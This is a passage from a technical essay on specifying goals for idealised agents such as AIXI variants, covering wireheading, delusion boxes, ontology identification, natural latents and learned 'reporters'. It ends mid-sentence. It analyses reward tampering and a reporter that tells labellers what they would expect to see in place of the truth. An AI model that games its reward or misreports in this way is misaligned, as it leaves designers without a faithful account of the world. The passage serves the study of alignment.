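$$U(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\omega_{1:n}}U(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\omega_{1:n}}U(\omega')$$

where $\omega'$ runs over all histories that begin with the same $n$ steps. Once enough of the history is fixed, the rest can change the utility by only a tiny amount. The pressing example fails because a history of endless waiting has a utility of 0, while histories that match it for a million steps and then include a press have a utility of almost 1.

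They prove that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function of the history, including one based on the number shown on a rewired counter. Their utility functions also assign values to histories that end early, so the result covers the interpretation of semimeasure loss as death. If there are finitely many possible actions and inputs, a continuous $U$ is also bounded, so it avoids de Blanc's problem.

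Designers can make a paperclip goal continuous by discounting, so that later results count for less. If each step of delay in the pressing example reduced the value by 10%, the best time to press would be step 4. But discounting changes the goal. At the same rate, the agent would prefer one paperclip now to 37,000 a hundred steps later.

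## Goals defined over the program that runs the world

A utility function over histories gives the same score to a real paperclip factory and a perfect fake, but different programs produce them. The program for the real one computes a factory full of steel wire and sends the agent a picture of it, while the program for the fake computes only the picture. AIXI's equation already includes both programs, but uses them only to calculate the probability of each input. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) proposed scoring the programs themselves.

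Mennen argues that the environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility function should take a program $q$ and a sequence of actions $a_{1:m}$. It doesn't need the agent's inputs, because $q$ computes them from the actions.

### Moving the score inside the sum

Hutter's equation is often written with the programs hidden inside the prior:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{k:m}\mid e_{<k},a_{1:m})$$

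Writing $U(q,a_{1:m})$ in place of the rewards would make no sense here, because $q$ appears nowhere in the formula. Mennen therefore expands the prior into the programs it stands for:

$$\xi(e_{k:m}\mid e_{<k},a_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<k})=e_{<k}}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

The denominator depends only on the past, so it is the same for every action the agent could take now, and Mennen drops it. All the programs in the numerator produce the same inputs, and so the same rewards. He can therefore multiply each program's weight by the reward sum separately:

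$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rewards now stand next to $q$, and he can replace them with the new utility function:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The maxima stay outside the sum over programs because the agent has to choose each action based on the inputs it has seen, without knowing which of the remaining programs is the true one.

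This agent is AIXI if $U$ runs $q$ and adds up the rewards, and Heinisch's agent if $U$ runs $q$ and scores the resulting history. $U$ can also score things that never reach the agent, such as zeros on a part of the program's memory tape that has no effect on its output. For a paperclip maximiser, $U$ would run $q$ with the chosen actions and count the paperclips it computes. Rewiring the display on the production counter would not increase $U$, because a program that models the rewiring computes a different display but no extra paperclips.

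Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. That is right if $U$ correctly identifies paperclips in every program. The formula relies on this but doesn't specify how $U$ would do it.

Mennen also assumes that $U$ is bounded, because otherwise the sum might not converge. Heinisch's agent avoided the problem that de Blanc described because it had a fixed last cycle. That doesn't solve the problem for Mennen's agent, because infinitely many programs fit each history, and some fairly short ones compute an enormous number of paperclips between one input and the next.

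An agent with no last cycle raises another difficulty. Hutter's AIXI plans up to a finite horizon, but a $U$ that sees only the actions up to the horizon lacks some of the information that determines what happens. Mennen therefore compares complete policies over an infinite future:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\;\sup_{p}\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<k})=e_{<k}}U(q,a^{pq}_{1:\infty})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the policies that agree with the past actions and take $a_k$ next, and $a^{pq}_{1:\infty}$ is the sequence of actions produced when policy $p$ interacts with program $q$. The supremum replaces the maximum because there may be no best policy, for example when waiting one more step before pressing a button always earns more.

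Mennen proves that his agent attains the supremum if, for each program, $U$ is continuous in the actions, much as Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous in the history. The proof works because programs whose utilities have yet to settle make up a shrinking share of the total weight over time, and the bound on $U$ limits their effect on expected utility.

For designers who don't accept the condition, he suggests that the agent choose a tiny $\varepsilon$ at the start, pick any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and follow it for ever. If pressing at step $t$ earns $1-1/t$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent could commit to pressing at step 1,001 or any later step.

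### The lever and the screen

Suppose a lever makes a screen show 1,000 new paperclips. Two programs fit everything the agent has seen and will give it the same inputs whatever it does. In one program the lever makes real paperclips, and in the other it changes only the image. The agent can pull the lever or take 10 paperclips that exist in both programs. With numbers this small, we can let $U$ be the number of paperclips.

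| Program with real clips | Program with only the image | Probability that the clips are real | Expected clips from the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 23 bits | 8/9 | 889 |
| 21 bits | 20 bits | 1/3 | 333 |
| 30 bits | 20 bits | 1/1025 | 0.98 |

The agent pulls the lever in the first two cases and takes the 10 paperclips in the third. It pulls the lever as long as the program with real clips is at most six bits longer than the other program. An agent whose score is the number on the screen pulls the lever every time.

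No observation will distinguish the two programs, so their relative weight stays the same as in the prior. That would change if there were a door behind the screen and the programs predicted different views through it. Looking first would then be worth about 1.1 paperclips in the first case, because the agent could switch to the certain 10 if it saw an empty room. In the third case, looking would be worth about 0.97. If the agent had to give up one paperclip to open the door, it would look in the first case but not in the third.

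### An agent that has a reason to look

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, based a design on this interest in accurate information. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he compares it to caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model rather than his observations, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

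His agent works in two steps. It first finds the single most probable model of its environment, given its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce this history and $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of $q$. Unlike Mennen's programs, these models can include chance, so one model can reach the same history through different sequences of internal states $z$. In the second step, the agent therefore averages the utility over those sequences:

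$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

In Hibbard's example, the environment contains a single bit $s$, which it sets by a coin toss every fourth step and leaves unchanged in between. The agent sees a bit $o$, which normally equals $s$, but it can use a simple delusion box to set $o$ to either value. At each step it also guesses the next value of $s$, and it scores 1 if the guess is right.

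The agent first spends a long training period learning how its environment works. If it overwrites $o$ for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which Hibbard wrote in advance in terms of "the environment variable that is observed". The agent matches this description to $s$ in its learned model.

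An agent that watches $s$ can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it scores an average of 0.875. An agent that always uses the box has to guess every time and averages 0.5. Leaving the box alone therefore scores higher. If Hibbard had defined success as matching $o$, the agent could have set $o$ to agree with its guess and scored 1 at every step.

The agent needs an accurate observation only once every four steps, just after the coin toss, so it could use the delusion box on the other three without losing any utility. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further observations. He also says that his two examples are not a general proof. In the other example, the agent never observes the variable it cares about and has to infer it from two others. It has a reason to keep observing because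 the usual pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step.

The description in the utility function also has to match something in the learned model. Designers can write this description directly for an environment they know completely, such as chess, but can't write one for an environment they know nothing about. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. He suggests descriptions that use text, images and recordings, which could, for example, identify a particular person. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

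Everitt and Hutter accept that an agent of this kind doesn't wirehead, because the value of an action contains no reward signal:

$$V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

They compare the choice to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person the most pleasant delusions. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent that cares about the state of the world would refuse. They see a drawback in having the agent evaluate $u$ on its own internal description of the world. If that description is inside a neural network that the designers can't read, $u$ may be very hard to write.

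Hibbard's agent also acts on a single model, whereas Mennen's averages over all of them. In the middle case of the lever example, Hibbard's agent would adopt the shorter program, expect no real paperclips from the lever and take the 10, while Mennen's would pull the lever for an expected 333. Hibbard's approach loses expected paperclips in this case, but it gives him a utility function that a computer can evaluate. He proves this for two standard kinds of finite model, Markov decision processes and dynamic Bayesian networks, provided that the procedure for matching descriptions always halts.

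### Why a goal over histories can give the same choices

Heinisch proved that goals over environments and goals over histories can express exactly the same choices. One direction is immediate, because a utility function $U(h)$ over histories becomes a goal over environments if we set $U_q(h)=U(h)$ for every environment $q$.

For the other direction, start with a utility function $U(q,a)$ over programs and actions. For each complete history $h$, with actions $a$ and inputs $e$, define

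$$\bar U(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a)}{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

This is the average utility of the programs that fit $h$. Heinisch's agent multiplies the utility of a history by the total weight of the programs that fit it, which is the denominator of this fraction. The two cancel and leave

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=e}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a)$$

which is the innermost sum in Mennen's formula. Since this holds for every complete history, all the sums and maxima outside it have the same values too, and the two agents take the same actions.

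In the first lever case, $\bar U$ assigns 889 to the history in which the agent pulls the lever and sees 1,000 paperclips. The lemma weakens Yudkowsky's contrast between functions of sense data and qualities of the external universe, because for any bounded $U$ over programs, some function of actions and sense data leads to the same behaviour.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use a similar conversion to compare an agent's goal with its designer's. The designer's utility function is defined over states of the world, while the agent's is defined over histories. They convert the designer's function to one over histories by taking its expected value given what the agent has seen, and they define misalignment as the expected difference between this converted function and the agent's own. They then prove that the agent's value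 to its designer is at least the agent's expected utility under its own function, minus the misalignment. Their conversion takes its probabilities from the true environment, whereas $\bar U$ takes them from the agent's prior. The converted function and $\bar U$ can therefore differ if the prior is wrong about things the agent hasn't seen, even if the designer writes $U$ perfectly.

Designers who wrote $\bar U$ directly would have to do the agent's reasoning in advance, by deciding for every possible history how likely it is that the paperclips in it are real. With $U(q,a)$, they judge one fully described world at a time and leave the averaging to the agent. They can also keep $U$ if they later change the prior, but they would have to change $\bar U$, which gives the same history a value of 889 under one prior and 0.98 under another.

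Heinisch's own reason for tentatively preferring the goal over environments is computability. She calls a function enumerable if a program can approach its values from below with better and better estimates. An enumerable goal over histories gives enumerable goals over environments, but an enumerable goal over environments may not give an enumerable goal over histories. To compute $\bar U$, the agent has to divide by the total weight of all programs that fit a history, and it can only approach that weight from below. As its estimate of the weight rises, the fraction falls, so the estimates of $\bar U$ may go up and down as they converge.

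Her version of the formula has a weakness that Mennen's does not, because it sums over semimeasures, which assign probabilities to inputs, instead of over individual programs. If a semimeasure contains only those probabilities, it has no internal state in which a paperclip could exist, so a goal defined over semimeasures can't refer to unobserved paperclips.

### Paperclips that no experiment could detect

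The lengths of the two programs determine what the agent does with the lever, but those lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Translating programs from one computer to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough to describe an interpreter. Hutter considered the choice unimportant, and for prediction it usually is, because data eventually outweigh any fixed number of bits. But no such data exist for the lever, so two agents that use different computers could disagree about it forever. For example, the programs for the same two worlds could be 20 and 23 bits long on one computer, and 30 and 20 bits long on the other.

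In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of universal computer can be harmful even for ordinary AIXI. For almost any computable policy, they could construct a universal computer that makes AIXI follow it, as long as AIXI still expects a little reward from doing so. The resulting prior gives high weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy, and never finds out that doing so wouldn't have this result.

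Two programs can also differ in how they compute unobserved parts of the world. One might compute every factory in full, while another computes a factory only when the agent points a camera at it. The second program gives the agent the same inputs but contains fewer paperclips. The universal prior will often give more weight to the first program, since the second needs extra instructions for what to skip and how to fill it in later.

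Hibbard mentions another prior, Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, as a way to make the most probable program computable. It also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This prior would suit a paperclip maximiser badly, because a program can save time by leaving out unobserved paperclips. An agent with such a prior might keep its paperclips in front of cameras so that even a fast program would have to compute them.

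Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues that goals should not depend on differences of this kind. Her post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts from the fact that people care about things they don't see. A woman in Dominica may give money to a malaria charity and never observe the result. Likewise, "Clippy the paperclip maximizer" doesn't perceive every paperclip in the universe. But Kosoy shows that an agent may be unable to learn what to do if there is no restriction on how its reward depends on hidden states. In her example, two hypotheses recommend different actions and no experiment can distinguish them.

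An agent could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, which is the same idea as $\bar U$, and still get the same expected utility. But this changes the Bayesian regret, which is how far an agent falls short, on average, of one that knew the true environment from the start. In the first lever case, an agent that knew the truth would expect 890 paperclips, since it would take the certain 10 whenever the clips were fake. The real agent expects 889, so its regret is about 1.1. After the replacement, the better-informed agent has to score the lever as if it didn't know the truth either. It also gets 889, so the calculated regret is zero even though the real agent has learned nothing.

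Kosoy's solution is to define a state by how the environment would respond to every possible course of action. Two states that no experiment could tell apart, even statistically, count as one. She allows any reward function over these states, as long as it is continuous and gives a probabilistic mixture of states the probability-weighted average of their rewards. She proves that for every such function there is an experiment the agent could run from the current state that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

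This still allows an agent to care about paperclips it can't see at the moment. Kosoy imagines Clippy outside a closed box that contains scrap metal, mechanical arms worked by levers, and disruptive mice. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the arms move wildly and ruins whatever they have made. It can learn what the levers do by opening the shutter now and then, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to make and keep paperclips.

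The two programs in the lever example give the same inputs whatever the agent does, so in Kosoy's scheme they are the same state and must have the same reward. The prior no longer determines the agent's choice, but the designers must now choose that reward, and the scheme doesn't specify whether to count the 1,000 paperclips.

A more serious problem arises when the agent can die. Kosoy considers a special input that the agent receives at every step after its death. All futures after death then look the same to the agent, so they count as one state with one fixed reward. A paperclip maximiser could not prefer a death that leaves a trillion paperclips behind to one that leaves none. Kosoy sees the same problem for a robot bodyguard that ought to step in front of a bullet. She could allow rewards that no experiment can reveal, but would then lose the guarantee that the agent can learn. She also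 suggests an external adviser who warns the agent about irreversible actions, and leaves the details to future work.

This is a good reason to keep a goal that can distinguish between unobservable outcomes, even though it makes the agent depend on its prior. The paperclip maximiser in the story must care about paperclips that exist after it is gone.

### When the true world is not on the list

Like AIXI, Mennen's agent has no hypothesis that contains an exact copy of itself, and neither does a cut-down version of the agent. If the agent is part of the world, $U$ receives only approximations of the world's true state as input.

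Those approximations may be excellent at predicting inputs, because the agent discards or downgrades the ones that are not. But nothing selects them for getting the number of paperclips right. Suppose the agent has two approximate models that include some chance. Model A gives a probability of 0.999 to each input that in fact arrives, but it counts ten times too many paperclips in a warehouse that the agent never sees. Model B counts the paperclips correctly and gives each input a probability of 0.99. If they start with equal weight, A is ahead by about 8,500 to 1 after 1,000 inputs:

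$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{1000}\approx 8{,}500$$

More data of the same kind would only increase A's lead. Because the agent picks the highest-scoring of many plans, it will tend to choose plans that fill the warehouse, where A overcounts.

One could require $U$ to change only slightly when a model is slightly wrong. But that requires a definition of "slightly wrong" for things the agent never observes, and accuracy about the inputs can't provide one. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report usually doesn't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Its bound on the agent's value holds without that assumption, but the misalignment in the bound depends on the true environment, which the designers don't know either.

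### What this means for the glider challenge

Yudkowsky's glider challenge, which assumes simple physics and unlimited computing power, avoids some of these objections. If the agent runs outside the grid and the grid's starting state is computable, the agent's hypotheses include the program that runs the grid. That program never makes a wrong prediction, so no program that gets the gliders wrong can predict better. Those objections apply again if the agent has to be a pattern of cells on the grid.

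The agent still has to deal with programs that make all the same predictions as the true one. Suppose it builds a device that fires gliders into empty space, where they travel for ever. A program that deletes each glider once it is out of range gives the agent the same inputs as the real grid. Deletion needs an extra rule, and if this rule takes 10 bits, the true program has 1,024 times the weight of the one that deletes gliders. Counting only these two programs, the agent is 99.9% sure that its gliders still exist, so it has a good reason to keep firing them. If the agent used a universal computer on which the program with deletion was shorter, it might see no reason to fire them.

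Mennen's formula therefore lets a glider maximiser score the programs that might be running its world, which AIXI's reward did not allow. Somebody still has to write a $U$ that finds the gliders in every program that fits the history, including programs that store the grid in compressed form or have no grid.

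## Finding paperclips in a model whose concepts were not fixed in advance

Suppose the designers of a paperclip maximiser know about atoms but nothing smaller. They define a paperclip as about $10^{22}$ iron atoms joined into a wire with three bends, and they write a utility function $U$ that goes through a program's list of atoms and counts the groups that match the definition. This works as long as every program the agent considers plausible stores its world as a list of atoms. Then the agent runs experiments with light and hot metal, and the programs that still fit its history store the values of quantum fields at points in space instead of a list of atoms. The paperclips on the table haven't changed, but $U$ can no longer count them.

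Mennen's agent needs a number from $U$ for every program it may come to believe. The designers could add a second definition for quantum fields, but the agent may later find a better theory that nobody has thought of. Even programs that agree on the physics can store it in different ways, so nobody can write a separate definition for each.

### What the agent does when its atoms disappear

*Ontology identification*, another entry in the Arbital reference work, examines this case with diamond in place of paperclips. It imagines a diamond maximiser, an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is much easier to define precisely than a paperclip, since its amount is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The entry also gives the agent unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the rest of the world, and no rivals, so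 that little else can go wrong.

The entry then imagines a variant of AIXI, AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are universes of classical atoms, as a physicist of about 1900 might have described them, and it can convert simulated light falling on its webcam into a predicted input. Every hypothesis represents atoms in the same format. For example, carbon might be type 6, and each atom might have a list of the atoms it is bound to, so $U$ only has to count the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

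The real universe runs on quantum mechanics, so all these hypotheses are wrong. The simplest one that fits the data describes an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe around that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

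Letting the agent believe in quantum fields doesn't help if $U$ can't interpret them. Suppose $U$ returns a constant $c$ for every program without atoms, and these programs have a total probability of $p$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$p\,c+(1-p)\,E[N\mid a,\ \text{the world is made of atoms}]$$

where $N$ is the amount of diamond. The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice, even if $p$ is 0.999999. An agent that is almost certain of quantum physics would behave exactly like one that had ruled it out.

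Nate Soares states the general problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. He also scores an agent by the amount of diamond, added up over time. People state their goals in terms of money, flight patterns or flourishing humans, but Hutter's environments are Turing machines (simple formal models of a computer), so somebody has to find these things in the machine. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem.

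He thinks any detailed model of a world with diamond in it probably has some part that corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model has some part that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. A solution would have to find the "flawed and leaky abstractions" that our goals refer to in a model with unknown physics.

*Ontology identification* gives an extreme example. The program that best predicts the agent's inputs might simulate a large universe in which a civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict those inputs. To find the diamonds in the agent's own world, $U$ would have to locate the civilisation and find a concept in its members' thoughts that resembles diamond. This would work only if the members had already counted the diamonds.

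### Translating the goal into the new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. Its opening example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so when the agent adopts quantum physics, it no longer knows how to evaluate a state. De Blanc keeps the original utility function and looks for a way to translate states of the new model into states of the old one.

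His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new state, and produces a sensor reading. The matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action $x$, and the matrix $A$ lists the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

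1. Choose a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. A new state may correspond to a mixture of old states, so each column of $\phi$ is a probability distribution. Choose a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, in the other direction. It needn't be an exact inverse.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result, and translate this back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same in reverse.
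3. Check that each model, with the help of the maps, also predicts the other's sensor readings.
4. Adjust both maps to minimise the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D\bigl(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\bigr)+D\bigl(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\bigr)+\sum_x D\bigl(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\bigr)+D\bigl(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\bigr)$$

5. Give each new state $j$ the average utility of the old states it maps to: $U_1(j)=\sum_i\phi_{ij}\,U_0(i)$.

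Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns. It measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and is zero when they are the same. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several solutions, and the best of 10 runs gave the map below. The last column is an extra case worked out from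 the same map.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, it would now prefer the fourth of the five and give the middle square about half as much value. Both squares are reasonable choices, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

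The two models don't match perfectly. If the agent moves right from the middle of the five squares, the new model predicts it will arrive in square 4. The prediction translated from the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and the right-hand end about 50%. De Blanc observes that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old model's squares, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the middle square of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time.

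De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. He leaves open how to deal with new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. The method could not handle a model of our world made of atoms or quantum fields, because its matrices need a row and a column for every possible state of the world.

A larger version would also have a problem that the corridor is too simple to show. Each column of $\phi$ must sum to 1, so every new state gets some old counterpart, even if nothing in the old model resembles it. A model containing only classical atoms has no state for the inside of a star, but the method would still assign the inside of a star a utility. The agent would tend to seek out any state that the translation overvalued, like the overcounted warehouse.

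### Keeping the old concepts as approximations

Engineers who learn quantum mechanics still believe in wings. *Ontology identification* suggests that a realistic agent would likewise have a multi-level map of the world. It would think in terms of wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering, and it would know in principle that each level is made from the one below. A new theory of physics would then add a level at the bottom, and a goal attached to the level of paperclips could remain unchanged.

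But when the entry was written, nobody had proposed a formal way to do probability theory with such a map, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent is also likely to revise its concepts long before it discovers new physics, because it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds or paperclips.

New levels also create new edge cases. An agent that learns about neutrons finds that carbon-14 atoms have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon atoms but form the same chemical bonds. The old definition of diamond doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, because the people who wrote it didn't know there was a choice to make. The entry compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, our definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, but we can't work out which definition to adopt even from all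 the facts about their brains.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have wrongly treated ontology identification as one problem when it is a range of problems of varying difficulty, with changes in a model's level of detail as one broad category. This seems right for the examples here, since the corridor with an extra square needs only a translation, while carbon-14 needs a decision.

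### Searching for the causes of pictures

Designers could make the search easier by restricting the agent to models they can read. *Ontology identification* gives the example of dynamic Bayesian networks, which Hibbard also used. These networks consist of variables with arrows from causes to effects, so a utility function could refer to "the cause of pictures of diamonds", a phrase with no clear meaning in an arbitrary program.

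Designers could also describe the structure they want. A carbon atom is six of one kind of particle near six of a second kind and six of a third, and in diamond it is bound to four similar atoms arranged in a tetrahedron. The agent would run this search again each time it changed its model. (As written, the description includes only carbon-12, so it settles the question of carbon-14 without anyone having thought about it.)

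A model in a readable format can still be hard to read, because the best network might use its variables to simulate some other program, which in turn simulates the world. A picture of a diamond also has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and whoever pressed the shutter. Paul Christiano has raised the possibility, which the entry records as a hack, that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent. If the agent couldn't tell whether it was one of them, it might conclude that the superintelligence was the most probable cause of its inputs.

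The entry recommends that the agent ask its programmers when it finds several matches. To do this, it has to find the programmers in its model, and if they are defined as being made of carbon atoms, it faces the same problem in identifying them. They may be easier to identify as whatever caused the agent's code to exist.

### The pointers problem

So far we have used the designers' concepts as the standard, assuming that "atom" and "paperclip" have clear meanings and that only the agent's model is hard to interpret. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that our concepts are also part of a model and may not correspond to anything outside it. An August 2026 post on open problems in AI alignment still cites his argument.

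Wentworth represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent with a causal model of the world. The model contains a few variables that the person observes, such as the light reaching their eyes, and many latent variables that they can only infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care mostly about the actual values of the latent variables rather than their own estimates of them.

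Someone might want ghosts to be happy in reality, but ghosts exist only as a latent variable in that person's model. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say what it means for the latent variables in a person's model to correspond to things in the world or in another agent's model, and which things, if any, they correspond to.

An AI that wants to help this person can use either the person's model of the world or its own. If it uses the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever the person is wrong. Its own model predicts better but may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The designers who defined paperclips by atoms have this problem, because their atoms were latent variables in a model that the agent has now replaced.

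Wentworth shows how two simple solutions fail. If the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, they will rank a world with mass graves in the news low, and the AI may learn that they prefer killings that go unreported. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they can't predict the effects of those actions well enough. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

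Wentworth doesn't think every pointer is empty. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees share a pattern, and that examining one tree tells you something about others. The pattern helps with prediction whichever model one uses. Wentworth and David Lorell later tried to turn this observation into a theorem.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

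- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. Everything the two parts have in common goes through $\Lambda$.
- Redundancy: you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a container. You can measure it in any small region. Once you know the temperature, the exact movements of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant region.

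The main theorem concerns any variable of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's $\Lambda^A$ is natural, then it is a function of Bob's $\Lambda^B$, so Bob's model contains everything needed to work it out. In the exact case, the proof is short. Redundancy means that there are functions with

$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

If we fix a value of $\Lambda^B$, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So each value of $\Lambda^B$ allows only one value of $\Lambda^A$.

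Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice wants the guarantee to hold for every mediating variable Bob might use, her own variable must be natural. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since it trivially explains everything it shares with $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose Alice's model has atoms and Bob's has quantum fields. They both examine two halves of a crystal and agree on what measurements of each half will show. If either half is enough to identify the crystal as diamond, and the halves have nothing else in common, then "diamond" is a natural latent. Bob's variables must then determine whether the crystal is diamond, even if none of them refers to a carbon atom.

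Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the errors. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and knowing the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's answer. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

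The result is real progress on Soares's problem, because it gives a condition under which a concept must survive a change of theory. It also fits what we see in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But several gaps remain between the theorem and a working paperclip maximiser:

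- The two models have to agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An agent adopts quantum physics because it predicts some things differently, so the theorem covers only the observations that the atomic theory already got right.
- Many concepts aren't natural latents. Two photographs of the same paperclip both show that it is a paperclip, but they also share its colour and scratches, so "paperclip" alone fails the mediation condition.
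- The theorem says that a translation exists, but not where in Bob's model to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.
- A maximiser also has to count. The number of paperclips in a sealed warehouse may leave no trace anywhere else, so it fails the redundancy condition. Natural latents might help to define what a paperclip is, but the agent would need something more to tell how many there are.

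An average error of 0.12 bits may also include serious mistakes in rare cases. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell called their conditions a first step and hoped others would build on them.

### Teaching the concept with examples

The designers may not need to define a paperclip. The agent could first learn a model of the world from large amounts of data. The designers could then show it examples, label each one "paperclip" or "not a paperclip", and train a small program, which researchers call a reporter, to predict the label from the model's internal state.

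They hope to get a "direct translator", which reports whether the model contains a paperclip at that place. But another program fits the labels just as well. It works out what a human labeller would see and reports what the labeller would say. The two programs give the same answer on every example that people label correctly but different answers on a convincing fake, just as Cohen's box and camera hypotheses differed on a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

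Labelling mistakes make matters worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 1% of them wrong. A direct translator has to treat those 100 mistakes as random noise, and under a simplicity prior this puts it at a disadvantage of

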